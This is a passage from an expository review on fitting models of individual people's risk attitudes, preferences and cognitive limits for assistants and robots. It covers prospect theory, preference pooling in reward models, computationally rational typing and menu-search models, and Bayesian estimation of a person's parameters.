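The same paper does fit individuals in an appendix, where 17 people played two maze games with uncertain rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's moves in one game and tested them on the other, and the risk-aware model predicted the new moves better. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 gave up some expected reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. At least ten players must have done both, so calling them "cautious" or "bold" would be misleading. The appendix doesn't test whether a player's own parameters predict better than parameters fitted to all 17 players.

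Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a pilot study in which ten people held a robot's handle. On each trial, the robot either carried the handle towards a target or pushed it sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax beforehand or make the effort to brace against a push. Five braced almost regardless of the odds, while the other five braced more often as a push became more likely.

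Lin and colleagues then fitted a prospect-theory model to each participant separately. One parameter was the penalty for effort, relative to the value of a successful reach. It was 0.01, the lowest value allowed, for each of the five participants who always braced, and between 1.14 and 1.55 for the others. The mean, about 0.65, describes none of the ten. However, the estimates of how people distort probabilities changed a lot when the fitting procedure started from different values, and an ordinary logistic regression fitted the choices about as well. The robot never used the fitted parameters to adapt to anyone.

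In a larger study, *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people to choose a route through a supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic. The slowest route took 20 minutes and carried the least risk that a sick shopper would cough on them, while the fastest took five minutes and carried the most. Attitudes varied similarly, with some people favouring fast, risky routes and others slow, safe ones. Their self-rated willingness to take risks did not match their choices, much as people's self-descriptions did not match their gambles in Basel and Berlin.

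Suresh and colleagues also report that prospect theory captured the choices better than expected risk did. But prospect theory could not have scored worse, because they scored it by whichever of three patterns of behaviour came closest to a person's choices, and one of the three was the expected-risk pattern.

The robots in these studies would also need to know the odds their partner faces. Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Risky Choices in Unknown Environments*, developed a method for cases where the modeller sees only a person's choices and their outcomes. One component learns the distribution of outcomes, and another estimates the person's risk attitude. The researchers used the method to model the risk attitudes of professional esports teams.

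Using the wrong model of risk can also distort what a machine learns about a person's values. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that moved among pedestrians and learned from a simulated user's comparisons of its actions. Some users maximised expected utility, while others overweighted rare events and were averse to losses. A learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions for risk-sensitive users than one that also estimated risk attitude. Tung and colleagues suggest that it wrongly attributed the users' caution to a difference in what they valued. But the simpler learner did better when users maximised expected utility, because the extra parameters only made learning less efficient.

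None of these studies compared a robot that uses each partner's own risk parameters with one that uses the same parameters for everyone. So for risk in human-robot collaboration, the 17.5 points in the example are still only a calculated figure.

### What a reward model learns from pooled ratings

Research on training language models gives a more developed account of what is lost by averaging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. Developers usually assume that raters choose by the noisy-rational formula, which is called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. They also assume that one set of scores fits everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result a "mythical user".

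*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes a single preference model trained on comparisons from raters who differ in ways its inputs don't capture. With enough data, the model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives. This measures how often people prefer an answer but not how strongly they prefer it.

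One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 20% of its users have low incomes, and that information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for such students, is worth 10 points to each of them. The other 80% find it a small nuisance, worth −1. (These values are invented.) Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But only 20% of users prefer an answer that includes it to one that doesn't, so a chatbot trained on their comparisons learns to leave it out.

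The trouble isn't only that majorities outvote minorities. Suppose 100 travellers rank a night train, a flight and a coach:

| Ranking | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Train, flight, coach | 51 |
| Flight, train, coach | 4 |
| Flight, coach, train | 44 |
| Coach, flight, train | 1 |

The train beats the flight by 51 to 49 and the coach by 55 to 45, but the flight beats the coach by 99 to 1. Overall, the flight wins 74% of its comparisons and the train wins 53%. The reward model ranks the flight first, even though a majority prefers the train to each alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this mismatch can occur even when the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average utility.

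No single set of scores can reproduce these choices either. If a single noisy-rational traveller preferred the train to the flight 51% of the time and the flight to the coach 99% of the time, they would prefer the train to the coach about 99% of the time, but the actual figure is 55%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can fit every individual but not the population.

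A better way of pooling would not always solve the problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if the comparisons are anonymous, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. They also point out that ignoring intensity is sometimes good, because giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. But Borda counts give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since exaggeration can shift the common result. A rater whose answers affected only their own assistant would have little reason to exaggerate.

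Gölz and colleagues measured how bad the loss can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method actually delivers, in the worst case. With utilities between 0 and 1 and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β is the consistency of people's choices, as before. The limit is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, achieves it. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

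Suppose, for example, that β = 5 and about 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks A almost every time and the majority picks it about 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Yet A's average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. The limit arises because the minority's preference is ten times as strong, but A can't win more than 100% of the minority's comparisons.

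More data per person would remove the obstacle. Gölz and colleagues note that many noisy comparisons from one person reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant, because people pick A more consistently when they strongly prefer it than when they slightly prefer it. This is a reason to record who gave each answer.

Even a coarse division of users can help. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case: there are two responses and two equally common types of user, and each type values only a different one of the responses. Any policy that treats both types the same scores 1/2 on average, while a policy that is given the user's type can score 1.

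They then tested the idea on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Their learner saw one simulated comparison per person, along with the person's membership of overlapping groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the group-based policy, 1.12 with coffees chosen at random and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Training on everyone's preferences raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random choice would have.

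The authors chose these groups partly by judgment, after some exposure to the data. Such groups would probably also help less with risk attitude, since age and sex are only weakly related to it.

### When the average is good enough

An average-partner model does no harm when every partner would choose the same option. In the opening example, the two types disagree only if the sure payment is between 32.5 and 65 points. Both want the payment if it is 70 points and the gamble if the payment is 30. Similarly, in Kwon and colleagues' driving survey, people chose the better option in 93% of trials when the expected rewards were far apart, and a model with no risk parameter would have predicted their choices well.

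The average also works when people differ little. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 and 1, the mean is still 0.75 and the assistant still gambles for everyone. The more cautious partner now values the gamble at 48.3, and so loses only 1.7 points. Cutting the spread in exponents to a fifth has cut the loss to about a tenth.

Pooled reward models follow a similar pattern. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues found that training on pooled comparisons differs from averaging individual choice probabilities, and that the difference depends on how widely preferences vary. Brodkey and colleagues proved that the loss within a group nearly disappears when almost all its members share a favourite answer and the policy is free to give it.

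Large disagreements can also be harmless if they are spread the same way for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a pooled reward model then ranks the options correctly by average utility. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer. Developers can look for such problems by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with ratings of helpfulness alone, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. When they mixed in ratings of harmlessness without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%. A low figure is a sign that something hidden is affecting the ratings, but it doesn't identify which raters differ.

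Individual fitting also has to be accurate enough to do better than treating everyone as average. If the two original types are equally common, an assistant that sorts each partner into one of them does better than the best common policy as long as it errs less than 46% of the time. If only a tenth of partners are cautious, it has to err less than 11.5% of the time, because most of its mistakes deprive risk-neutral people of a gamble they wanted. The measures of risk attitude covered earlier may well not be that accurate. An assistant can limit the harm from these mistakes by treating a partner as typical until it has good evidence otherwise.

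Personalising can also damage behaviour that already worked. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) describes a study of robot-assisted feeding in which one method retrained the robot on each participant's preferences. The robot learned to slow down for cautious users, and participants found it more personal. But it sometimes failed to bring the spoon close enough to the mouth, and overall satisfaction did not improve.

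Finally, an average model is often enough when the partner can correct it with little effort. If rejecting the gamble takes a cautious partner effort worth 2 points, the loss falls from 17.5 to 2, and the assistant learns something about the partner. But the partner has to notice the mistake in time, and small corrections add up if the assistant never learns from them. Tom can reject a tight connection on a screen in a few seconds, but the noisy-rational robot's arm was in the way of the people stacking cups before they could object.

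## What does a general model of a person contain?

Before a developer can fit a model to Tom, someone has to write equations that describe everybody and decide which numbers in them may vary from person to person. The formula x^a is a very small model of this kind, in which everyone shares the same form but has their own exponent a. A fuller model describes a person's utility, capacities and experience, and includes a rule for predicting behaviour from all three.

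### Utility

The best-known rival to expected utility as a description of risky choices is prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, presented the version that researchers call cumulative prospect theory. It assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, instead of their total wealth. The value of a change x is

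v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b for losses

The exponents a and b set how quickly further gains and further losses stop mattering. The parameter λ sets how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Losses have the same formula with a separate exponent, δ. An exponent of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged. People typically have lower values, which give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. A gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is worth the weighted value of the gain plus the weighted value of the loss. If there are several possible gains, the weight on each is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better, which is why the theory is called cumulative.

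Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions, then estimated each student's parameters separately. The median estimates were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

Take a coin toss that pays $130 on heads and costs $100 on tails. The table compares someone with the median parameters and someone who differs only in having λ = 1:

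| | λ = 2.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning $130 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Weight of heads | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Value of losing $100 | −129.5 | −57.5 |
| Weight of tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value of the toss | −28.3 | 4.4 |

Refusing is worth 0, so the median person refuses and the other accepts.

The decision weights help to explain why most players in Kwon and colleagues' maze games preferred a 5% chance of 25 points to a sure 2, yet gave up points to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. The median parameters predict both the risk-taking and the caution. With them, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.13, so the gamble is worth 2.2 and the sure points 1.8. A 5% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.11, so a player with these parameters would give up as much as 0.8 points to avoid a risk that loses 0.5 on average.

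That pattern is common enough to belong in the shared structure. Of the 25 students, 22 mostly took risks for unlikely gains and to escape likely losses, and mostly avoided risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. But the strength of these tendencies varied between students, and a student's willingness to take risks with likely gains was almost unrelated to their willingness to take risks with unlikely losses, with an average correlation of 0.05. So even for gambles over money, one risk parameter per partner is probably too few.

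Estimating five of them is hard, though. The students' valuations of the same gamble in different sessions correlated at only 0.55, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves called estimating such a complex model problematic. A dozen bookings are too few to estimate all five numbers for Tom.

The formulas also leave out the reference point. Arriving at ten o'clock is a loss for Tom if he was counting on dinner at home, but a gain if he had expected to spend the night at the airport. Tversky and Kahneman noted that no formal theory of this framing existed, so an assistant has to guess what Tom is comparing an outcome with before it can use λ.

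Models of utility often include two other terms. To represent impatience, a developer can divide the value of a reward that arrives after t days by 1 + k·t, where k is higher for more impatient people. To represent concern for others, the developer can add the other person's payoff multiplied by a weight that varies between individuals and is negative for someone spiteful.

### Capacities

Physical capacities are the easiest to model. *Users are individuals* treated Fitts' law as a fact about everyone, but the constants in it can differ between people. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) simulates typists whose fingers take

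time = m + n · log₂(D/W + 1)

to reach a key of width W at distance D. Each simulated typist has their own m and n, along with four numbers for how accurately they touch the screen. The law is shared, and the six numbers make up θ.

Limits on thinking are harder to model. Modellers often represent them only by β, the consistency parameter of the noisy-rational model, but that model's formula depends on how good an option is, not on how hard it is to find. Suppose Tom always picks the best of five direct flights, but never notices that he could save $200 by taking a train to a neighbouring airport. With a high β, the model predicts that he will find the train, and with a low β, it predicts mistakes among the direct flights, which he doesn't make.

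Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a limit on planning. They assume that a person runs a sound planning procedure but stops early. The number of steps before stopping is the inference budget, and it is latent because an observer sees only the resulting action. If π_n is the policy of someone who plans for n steps, then

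P(action | situation) = Σ P(n | person) · π_n(action | situation)

The sum runs over all budgets n, and people differ in how often they use each one. On this account, Tom's search ends before it reaches the train.

Planning afresh for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use procedures that build each step on the one before and can give an answer whenever they stop. Running such a procedure once, up to the largest budget, also gives the answers for all the smaller budgets.

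They tested the approach on three tasks. In the maze task, simulated agents headed for exits with different rewards, and the budget was the number of steps they looked ahead (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20). The colour task used records of 948 games between real people, in which a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget in that task was the number of times the players reasoned about how the other would use or understand the words. In the chess task, the budget was the number of positions a player considered before moving.

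| Task | What the model predicts | Inference budgets | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Next step | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The competing model in the maze and colour tasks is a noisy-rational model. The one used in chess varies how far players depart from their habitual moves when they search.

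The large advantage of Jacob and colleagues' model in the maze is weak evidence about people, because the simulated agents planned exactly as the model assumes. On human data its gains are tiny, and in one comparison the noisy-rational model did better. Predictive accuracy alone therefore gives developers little reason to switch from the noisy-rational model.

The better argument for budgets is that they can be interpreted. The inferred chess budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. In the colour task, the least successful pairs behaved as if the speaker described each colour literally, while in better pairs the speaker sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the description. The fitted noise parameter showed no clear pattern in that task. An assistant that learns only that Tom is noisy should expect mistakes everywhere,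 but if it learns that he looks two steps ahead, it can let him choose among the direct flights without help and mention the train. However, Jacob and colleagues estimated the human budgets for groups of players or games, so it remains open how well the method would work for one person.

### Experience

In the part of the model that covers experience, everyone has the same learning rule, such as Bayes' rule, and people differ mostly in the history that goes into it.

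Suppose an airport moves a flight from gate 12 to gate 30. Tom heard the announcement an hour ago and has forgotten it. Nadia was on the phone and never heard it. Both believe the flight leaves from gate 12 and walk there.

The difference matters for predicting what each of them will do next time. If Tom forgets half of what he hears within an hour, he will go wrong after about half of such announcements, and his θ needs a forgetting rate, like the one in *More Than Irrational*. Nadia may have an excellent memory, and the model can describe her mistake without any unusual parameter as long as it includes that the announcement never reached her.

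Tom and Nadia need different help, as do the forgetful driver and the one with the outdated map. To tell them apart, the assistant needs a record of what each partner had the chance to see and hear, as well as what they did. This requirement is hard to meet, because a travel assistant seldom knows who was on the phone.

Skills can also make behaviour look as if it came from a different capacity. Someone who has used the same software for ten years finds a menu item quickly because they remember where it is, but may be no faster than anyone else in a new program.

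### From limits to behaviour

A list of wants, limits and beliefs doesn't yet say what Tom will do. Computational rationality supplies the missing rule, that people follow the best policy open to them. Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, in *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior*, apply it to partially observable decision problems, like Tom's wait at the gate. In symbols, the rule is

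π_θ = argmax E[U_θ | π, environment], over all π in Π_θ

Here Π_θ is the set of policies that someone with these limits could carry out, and argmax means the policy in that set with the highest expected utility. The individual parameters therefore affect both what the person wants and which policies they can carry out.

The idea comes from the theory of artificial agents. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a bounded-optimal agent as one that behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. It contrasts this with a chess program that would choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that finds a decent move in time is better, even if it sometimes loses a piece. Similarly, a person's mistakes can result from a policy that works well overall for someone with their memory and eyesight.

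This rule lets a general model predict behaviour that nobody has observed. Suppose the security queue takes 20 minutes on most days but 80 minutes on one day in twenty, and travellers can't tell which it will be. Each minute they allow for the queue lowers their utility by half a point. Missing the flight lowers Tom's utility by 800 points and Nadia's by 200.

Tom and Nadia each lose 40 points if they allow 80 minutes. If they allow 20 minutes, they each lose 10 points plus the expected loss from missing the flight, for a total of 10 + 0.05 × 800 = 50 for Tom and 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20 for Nadia. So Tom always allows 80 minutes and Nadia always allows 20.

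Then the airport starts publishing the queue length each morning. The best policy for both is now to allow 20 minutes on ordinary days and 80 on bad ones. A model that keeps their parameters and solves the problem again will predict this change, although Tom has never allowed 20 minutes and Nadia has never allowed 80. A model based on their past habits would predict that they keep behaving differently, even though the new information has removed the reason for the difference.

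The prediction is reliable only if Tom notices the published times, trusts them and has a few trips to adjust to them, and if his dread of missing a flight stays the same. The theory best describes behaviour that has settled down.

### A model of typing

Typing on a phone is a good test of this scheme because it involves wants, limits and learned skills within a second. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) presents WSTypist, a model of how people use the suggested words above a phone keyboard. Picking a suggestion can save keystrokes, but the typist has to look away from the keys to find it.

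The simulated typist repeatedly decides where to look (at the keyboard, the text or the suggestions), what to do with the finger and how fast to move it. Shifting the gaze takes 200 milliseconds, and working out the spelling of a further syllable adds 50. The typist sees only what it is looking at and has an imperfect memory of the rest. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy under these conditions. At the end of each word the reward is

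R = (1 − E^u) − g · T/L + r · pick

where E is the share of errors left in the word, T is the time taken, L is the length of the word, and pick is 1 if the typist chose a suggestion and 0 otherwise. The constants u and g set the importance of accuracy and speed.

Five parameters distinguish one typist from another:

| Part of the model | What all typists share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | A preference for fast, accurate typing | Satisfaction from using suggestions (r) |
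| Capacities | Uncertain memory of the text typed so far | Memory |
| Capacities | Time needed to see and read | Vision |
| Capacities | Slips of the finger | Finger control |
| Experience | A risk of misspelling that depends on how common a word is | Knowledge of spelling |

Li and Feit adjusted these parameters until the simulated typing resembled data from real typists, whose eye movements an earlier study had recorded. The averages were close:

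| | One finger: people | One finger: model | Two thumbs: people | Two thumbs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words completed with a suggestion | 23% | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| Gaze on the keyboard | 40% | 45% | 32% | 39% |
| Keystrokes saved | 19% | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Words per minute | 36.5 | 34.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

Li and Feit stress that the model stays within one standard deviation of the human averages. This standard is fairly easy to meet because the typists varied so much. Among those using two thumbs, one standard deviation was almost 15 words per minute. The parameters could also move towards these averages.

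More impressively, the model also reproduced patterns it was not fitted to match. Both people and the model used suggestions most for words of about six letters and less for longer ones, where the keyboard's guesses were worse. The simulated typists also learned tricks that people use, such as leaving out an apostrophe and accepting a suggestion that adds it, or picking a similar word and editing it.

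The model can also reproduce differences between groups. The four fastest typists picked suggestions for 13% of words, and a version fitted to them did so for 15%. The model was less accurate for the four slowest, who pressed backspace 0.14 times per character, compared with 0.08 in the simulation. Li and Feit say the model can be tuned to a specific user, but their reported results are for groups.

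They then changed the keyboard and let the simulated typists practise until their behaviour settled. In one design, the best suggestion appeared inside the text and a shortcut key accepted it. The typists kept looking at the old list at first but gradually learned to ignore it, and their speed rose from 38 to 45 words per minute. In another test, more accurate suggestions did not always help. When accuracy reached 80%, the typists checked the list too often, found nothing they wanted and slowed down. With perfect suggestions they sped up again.

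These forecasts could hardly have come from a log of how people use today's keyboards, but nobody has yet tested them with people. In the closest thing to a test, nine typists who had switched off auto-correction used suggestions more than the others did, and the model showed the same difference. Li and Feit normally refitted the parameters to each group, though, so this was probably not a pure forecast.

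### Can such a model explain anything?

Some people use suggestions even when typing the word would be quicker, so the model gives them a reward, r, for using suggestions. An obvious objection is that with enough parameters like this, any behaviour is optimal for somebody. Even a mistake, such as walking into a lamp post, could be modelled as something the person enjoys.

This complaint is correct about the theory in general, since no experiment could refute the claim that people do their best within their limits. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), a study of how people retrieve words, says that bounded rationality makes precise predictions only after the modeller has specified the costs and their relative weights.

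A particular model can fail, however, if its limits are not drawn from the behaviour it has to explain. Li and Feit, for instance, took their timings from earlier research. The menu study, *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, shows how such a model can fail. Its participants looked for a word in a menu of eight items and sometimes had to conclude that it wasn't there. The simulated user learned a search strategy in which every glance took time.

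At first, the researchers fitted only the length of a glance. A value of 400 milliseconds from the literature gave an average search time of 1.49 seconds, while people took 0.92 seconds. A fitted value of 244 milliseconds gave 0.93 seconds, but the model still wrongly predicted that searches would take longer when the word was missing from the menu. People took about 0.5 seconds in that case and 1 second when the word was there. Refitting the glance length to both cases did not fix this, because the simulated user had to look through the menu before giving up, while real users often seemed to know after one glance that the word was missing.

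The researchers therefore added a delay for selecting an item and a chance of recalling the whole menu at once. The predicted times became 0.57 and 0.98 seconds. The researchers then gave the simulated user peripheral vision, so that it could see neighbouring items. The final model predicted 2.0 glances when the word was missing and 2.2 when it was present, while people made 1.9 and 2.2. This agreement is some evidence for the model because the researchers fitted it only to search times, although they added peripheral vision partly because earlier versions predicted too many glances.

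Ideally, errors in such a theory force specific changes, as they did here. But when the researchers added peripheral vision to the model, the estimated chance of recalling the menu fell from 87% to 69%, even though the users' memories hadn't changed. A parameter labelled "memory" depends on what else the model contains, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a clinical measurement.

The same caution applies to the individual models in that study. For most of the five users, parameters fitted to them individually reduced the errors on at least three of four measures. But the researchers compared the predictions with the same data they had used to fit each user, which favours the individual models. The user who differed most from the average examined the menu unusually carefully before deciding that a word was missing, and no setting of the two fitted parameters captured this behaviour well.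 Perhaps some people differ in the structure that a general model assumes everyone shares.

### The cost of solving, and the missing general model

Finding the best policy can take too much computing for an assistant to do it while its partner waits. The menu model needed 20 million practice searches for each set of parameters tested, which took hours, and a full analysis took a cluster of computers about a day.

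Developers can do most of this work in advance. *More Than Irrational* computes the policies for a set of possible memory limits before interacting with the user. Li and Feit give their simulated typist the five parameters as input during training, so one trained program can simulate many kinds of people. These methods make the computation practical for small tasks. Planning a career or a course of treatment involves so many possible situations that the best policy may be impractical to compute, in which case the modeller will have to use an approximation.

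There may also be no single best policy. When the researchers trained the menu model three times, it learned three different ways of looking through the menu, and none showed real users' strong tendency to look at the fifth item. They concluded that several strategies were probably almost equally good. When that happens, the theory doesn't determine which strategy Tom will use, and a record of his habits would predict it better. A sensible assistant would use both, relying on the record while the situation stays the same and on the model when it changes.

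The most serious gap is that no general model of a person exists. Researchers have built computationally rational models of eye movements, pointing, menu search, typing and driving, but each has its own actions, rewards and limits. Parts of these models can be reused. WSTypist took its basic design from earlier typing models, and when Li and Feit removed the word suggestions and refitted it, it generally matched ordinary typing better than one of those predecessors. However, this shows reuse only within typing. None of these studies estimates a person's memory from their typing and then uses the estimate to predict how they search a menu, let alone how they plan a journey. Measures of risk attitude agree poorly with each other, which suggests that two parameters with the same name may be only weakly related.

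A travel assistant might not need that much generality. With one model covering flights, trains, ferries and queues, it could apply what it learned about Tom in one of them to the others. Other researchers are trying to get breadth from data rather than a theory of limits, with models such as Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments.

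## How are one person's parameters inferred from behaviour?

Fitting a general model to Tom means estimating his parameters, and the main evidence is usually what he does. Bayes' rule turns that evidence into probabilities. Suppose an assistant thinks a new customer is equally likely to be like the cautious partner (a = 0.5) or the risk-neutral partner (a = 1) from the earlier example. It offers the customer a choice between 40 points for sure and a 50% chance of 100. The gamble's certainty equivalent c is 25 for the cautious type and 50 for the neutral type, so the sure payment is 15 points better than the gamble for the cautious type and 10 points worse for the neutral type.

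People make errors, so the assistant assumes that the chance of taking the sure payment rises smoothly with its advantage:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 · (40 − c)))

This is the noisy-rational model for two options, with certainty equivalents in place of expected utilities and a consistency of 0.1 per point. A cautious customer takes the sure payment with probability 0.82, and a neutral customer takes it with probability 0.27.

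If the customer makes the sure choice, the probability that they are cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.27) = 0.75. A second sure choice raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.97. Each sure choice multiplies the odds of "cautious" by about three, and each gamble divides them by about four, so one of each moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.43.

Even one choice is useful. An assistant that sorted customers by a single choice would be wrong about 23% of the time, and in the earlier example, individual fitting did better than the best common policy as long as the error rate was below 46%.

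But these figures assume that only two types of people exist. If the assistant also allows for a middle type with a = 0.75 and gives all three equal prior probabilities, two sure choices raise the probability of "cautious" to only 0.67, with the middle type at 0.26. The calculation also treats the customer's errors as independent. If the customer misread the offer in the same way both times, the second choice adds almost no evidence.

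Some offers also reveal much more than others. If the assistant had offered 70 points for sure, the cautious type would have accepted 99% of the time and the neutral type 88%, so accepting would have raised the probability of "cautious" only from 0.50 to 0.53.

### Borrowing from the population

Most parameters can take any value in a range, and the population usually has many people near the middle and few at the extremes. In that case, a machine should use partial pooling, which combines the person's own data with the population's:

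estimate = population average + reliability × (person's score − population average)

Suppose people value a 50% chance of 100 points at 40 points on average, and a single laboratory task suggests that Tom values it at 20. In a large meta-analysis, behavioural measures of risk attitude had an average reliability of 0.25. If Tom's task has that reliability, only a quarter of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people. The machine should therefore move its estimate only a quarter of the way from the average to Tom's score, which gives 35.

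More measurements justify a bolder estimate. The average of n comparable measures, each with reliability r, has a reliability of

n · r / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Starting from 0.25, this gives about 0.57 for four measures and 0.80 for twelve. If Tom's scores still averaged 20, his estimate would be about 29 after four tasks and 24 after twelve.

The next table shows the expected squared error of three ways to estimate a person's true value, in units where the true values have a variance of 1.

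| Number of measures | Person's own scores only | Population average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With one measure, using Tom's score alone is three times as bad as treating him as average. Partial pooling does better than both in every row, but with twelve measures it is only slightly better than using his scores alone.

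These gains depend on the measures capturing the same thing. Twelve tasks that correlated with one another at only 0.08, as the behavioural measures in Basel and Berlin did, would have a combined reliability of about 0.51 instead of 0.80. Partial pooling is also less accurate for people who really are unusual, because it pulls their estimates towards the average until they have supplied enough data. The simple formula suits a population with a single peak. If everyone were either cautious or neutral, it would often settle on a value between the two that describes nobody, whereas Bayes' rule with two types would not.

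Researchers often estimate the parameters of a population and its individuals together, using a hierarchical model. Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, did this with 1,205 people who had each made 64 choices between two gambles, some for themselves and some for the next participant. In their model, the value of a gamble is p · x^α, where p is the probability of the outcome x. Each person has one α for gains, another for losses, and two weights for how strongly these values affect their choices, one for choices made for themselves and one for choices made for others. They assumed that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution, and estimated that distribution and each person's parameters at the same time.

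The fitted model predicted 74.9% of the choices that Chen and colleagues had held back for testing. A neural network given the gambles but no information about the person predicted 70.1%. The two models also differ in form, so the gap doesn't measure only the benefit of fitting to the individual.

A second network provides a more useful comparison. It learned 200 numbers to represent each participant from that person's other choices, and it predicted 73.4% of choices correctly, slightly less than the model with four interpretable parameters. A third network did best, at 75.7%, when it received a few words from each participant about topics that interested them. However, the same participants appeared in the training and test data, so the network may have used these words partly to identify individual participants.

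### When the model can only be simulated

Applying Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour for each value of θ. For the gambles, a single formula gave the likelihood. For the menu-search model, the researchers wanted to infer a user's eyesight and memory from click times alone. Many different series of glances can take 0.9 seconds, so calculating the likelihood of a 0.9-second search would have required adding up the probabilities of all of them, which is much harder than simulating a search.

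Approximate Bayesian computation needs only the simulation. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior.
2. Simulate behaviour with that value.
3. Measure how far the simulated behaviour is from the real behaviour.
4. Keep the value if the two are close, and discard it otherwise.

After many repetitions, the values that remain approximate the posterior. Suppose a customer takes the sure payment in three of four choices. If a computer simulates 1,000 cautious customers and 1,000 neutral ones, about 399 of the cautious customers and 57 of the neutral ones will also take it exactly three times. Cautious customers therefore make up 399 / (399 + 57), or 87%, of the matches. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but this method requires only simulating customers and counting matches.

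Simulated and observed search times almost never match exactly, so the researcher has to decide how to measure the discrepancy and how much of it to tolerate. A generous tolerance keeps nearly every parameter value, so the result is little more than the prior, while a strict one discards nearly all the simulations. The measure can also hide a bad model, as it did when the menu researchers compared only overall search times.

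The menu model was far too slow for the researchers to discard most of their simulations, so *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* uses a variant called BOLFI. It fits a smooth curve to the discrepancies found so far, which predicts the discrepancy at untested values of θ and how uncertain each prediction is. BOLFI then simulates the value whose discrepancy could plausibly be lowest, because the prediction is low or very uncertain. According to the paper, this makes inference 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than other leading algorithms in the same family. BOLFI works only if small changes in θ cause small changes in the discrepancy.

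For the individual models, the researchers chose five users who ranged from typical to very unusual. They fixed the length of a glance and the delay for selecting an item, and inferred two parameters for each user:

| User | Chance of recalling the menu | Chance of seeing a neighbouring item |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 61% | 89% |
| S8 | 54% | 87% |
| S18 | 70% | 96% |
| S19 | 76% | 91% |
| S23 | 73% | 92% |
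| Population model | 69% | 93% |

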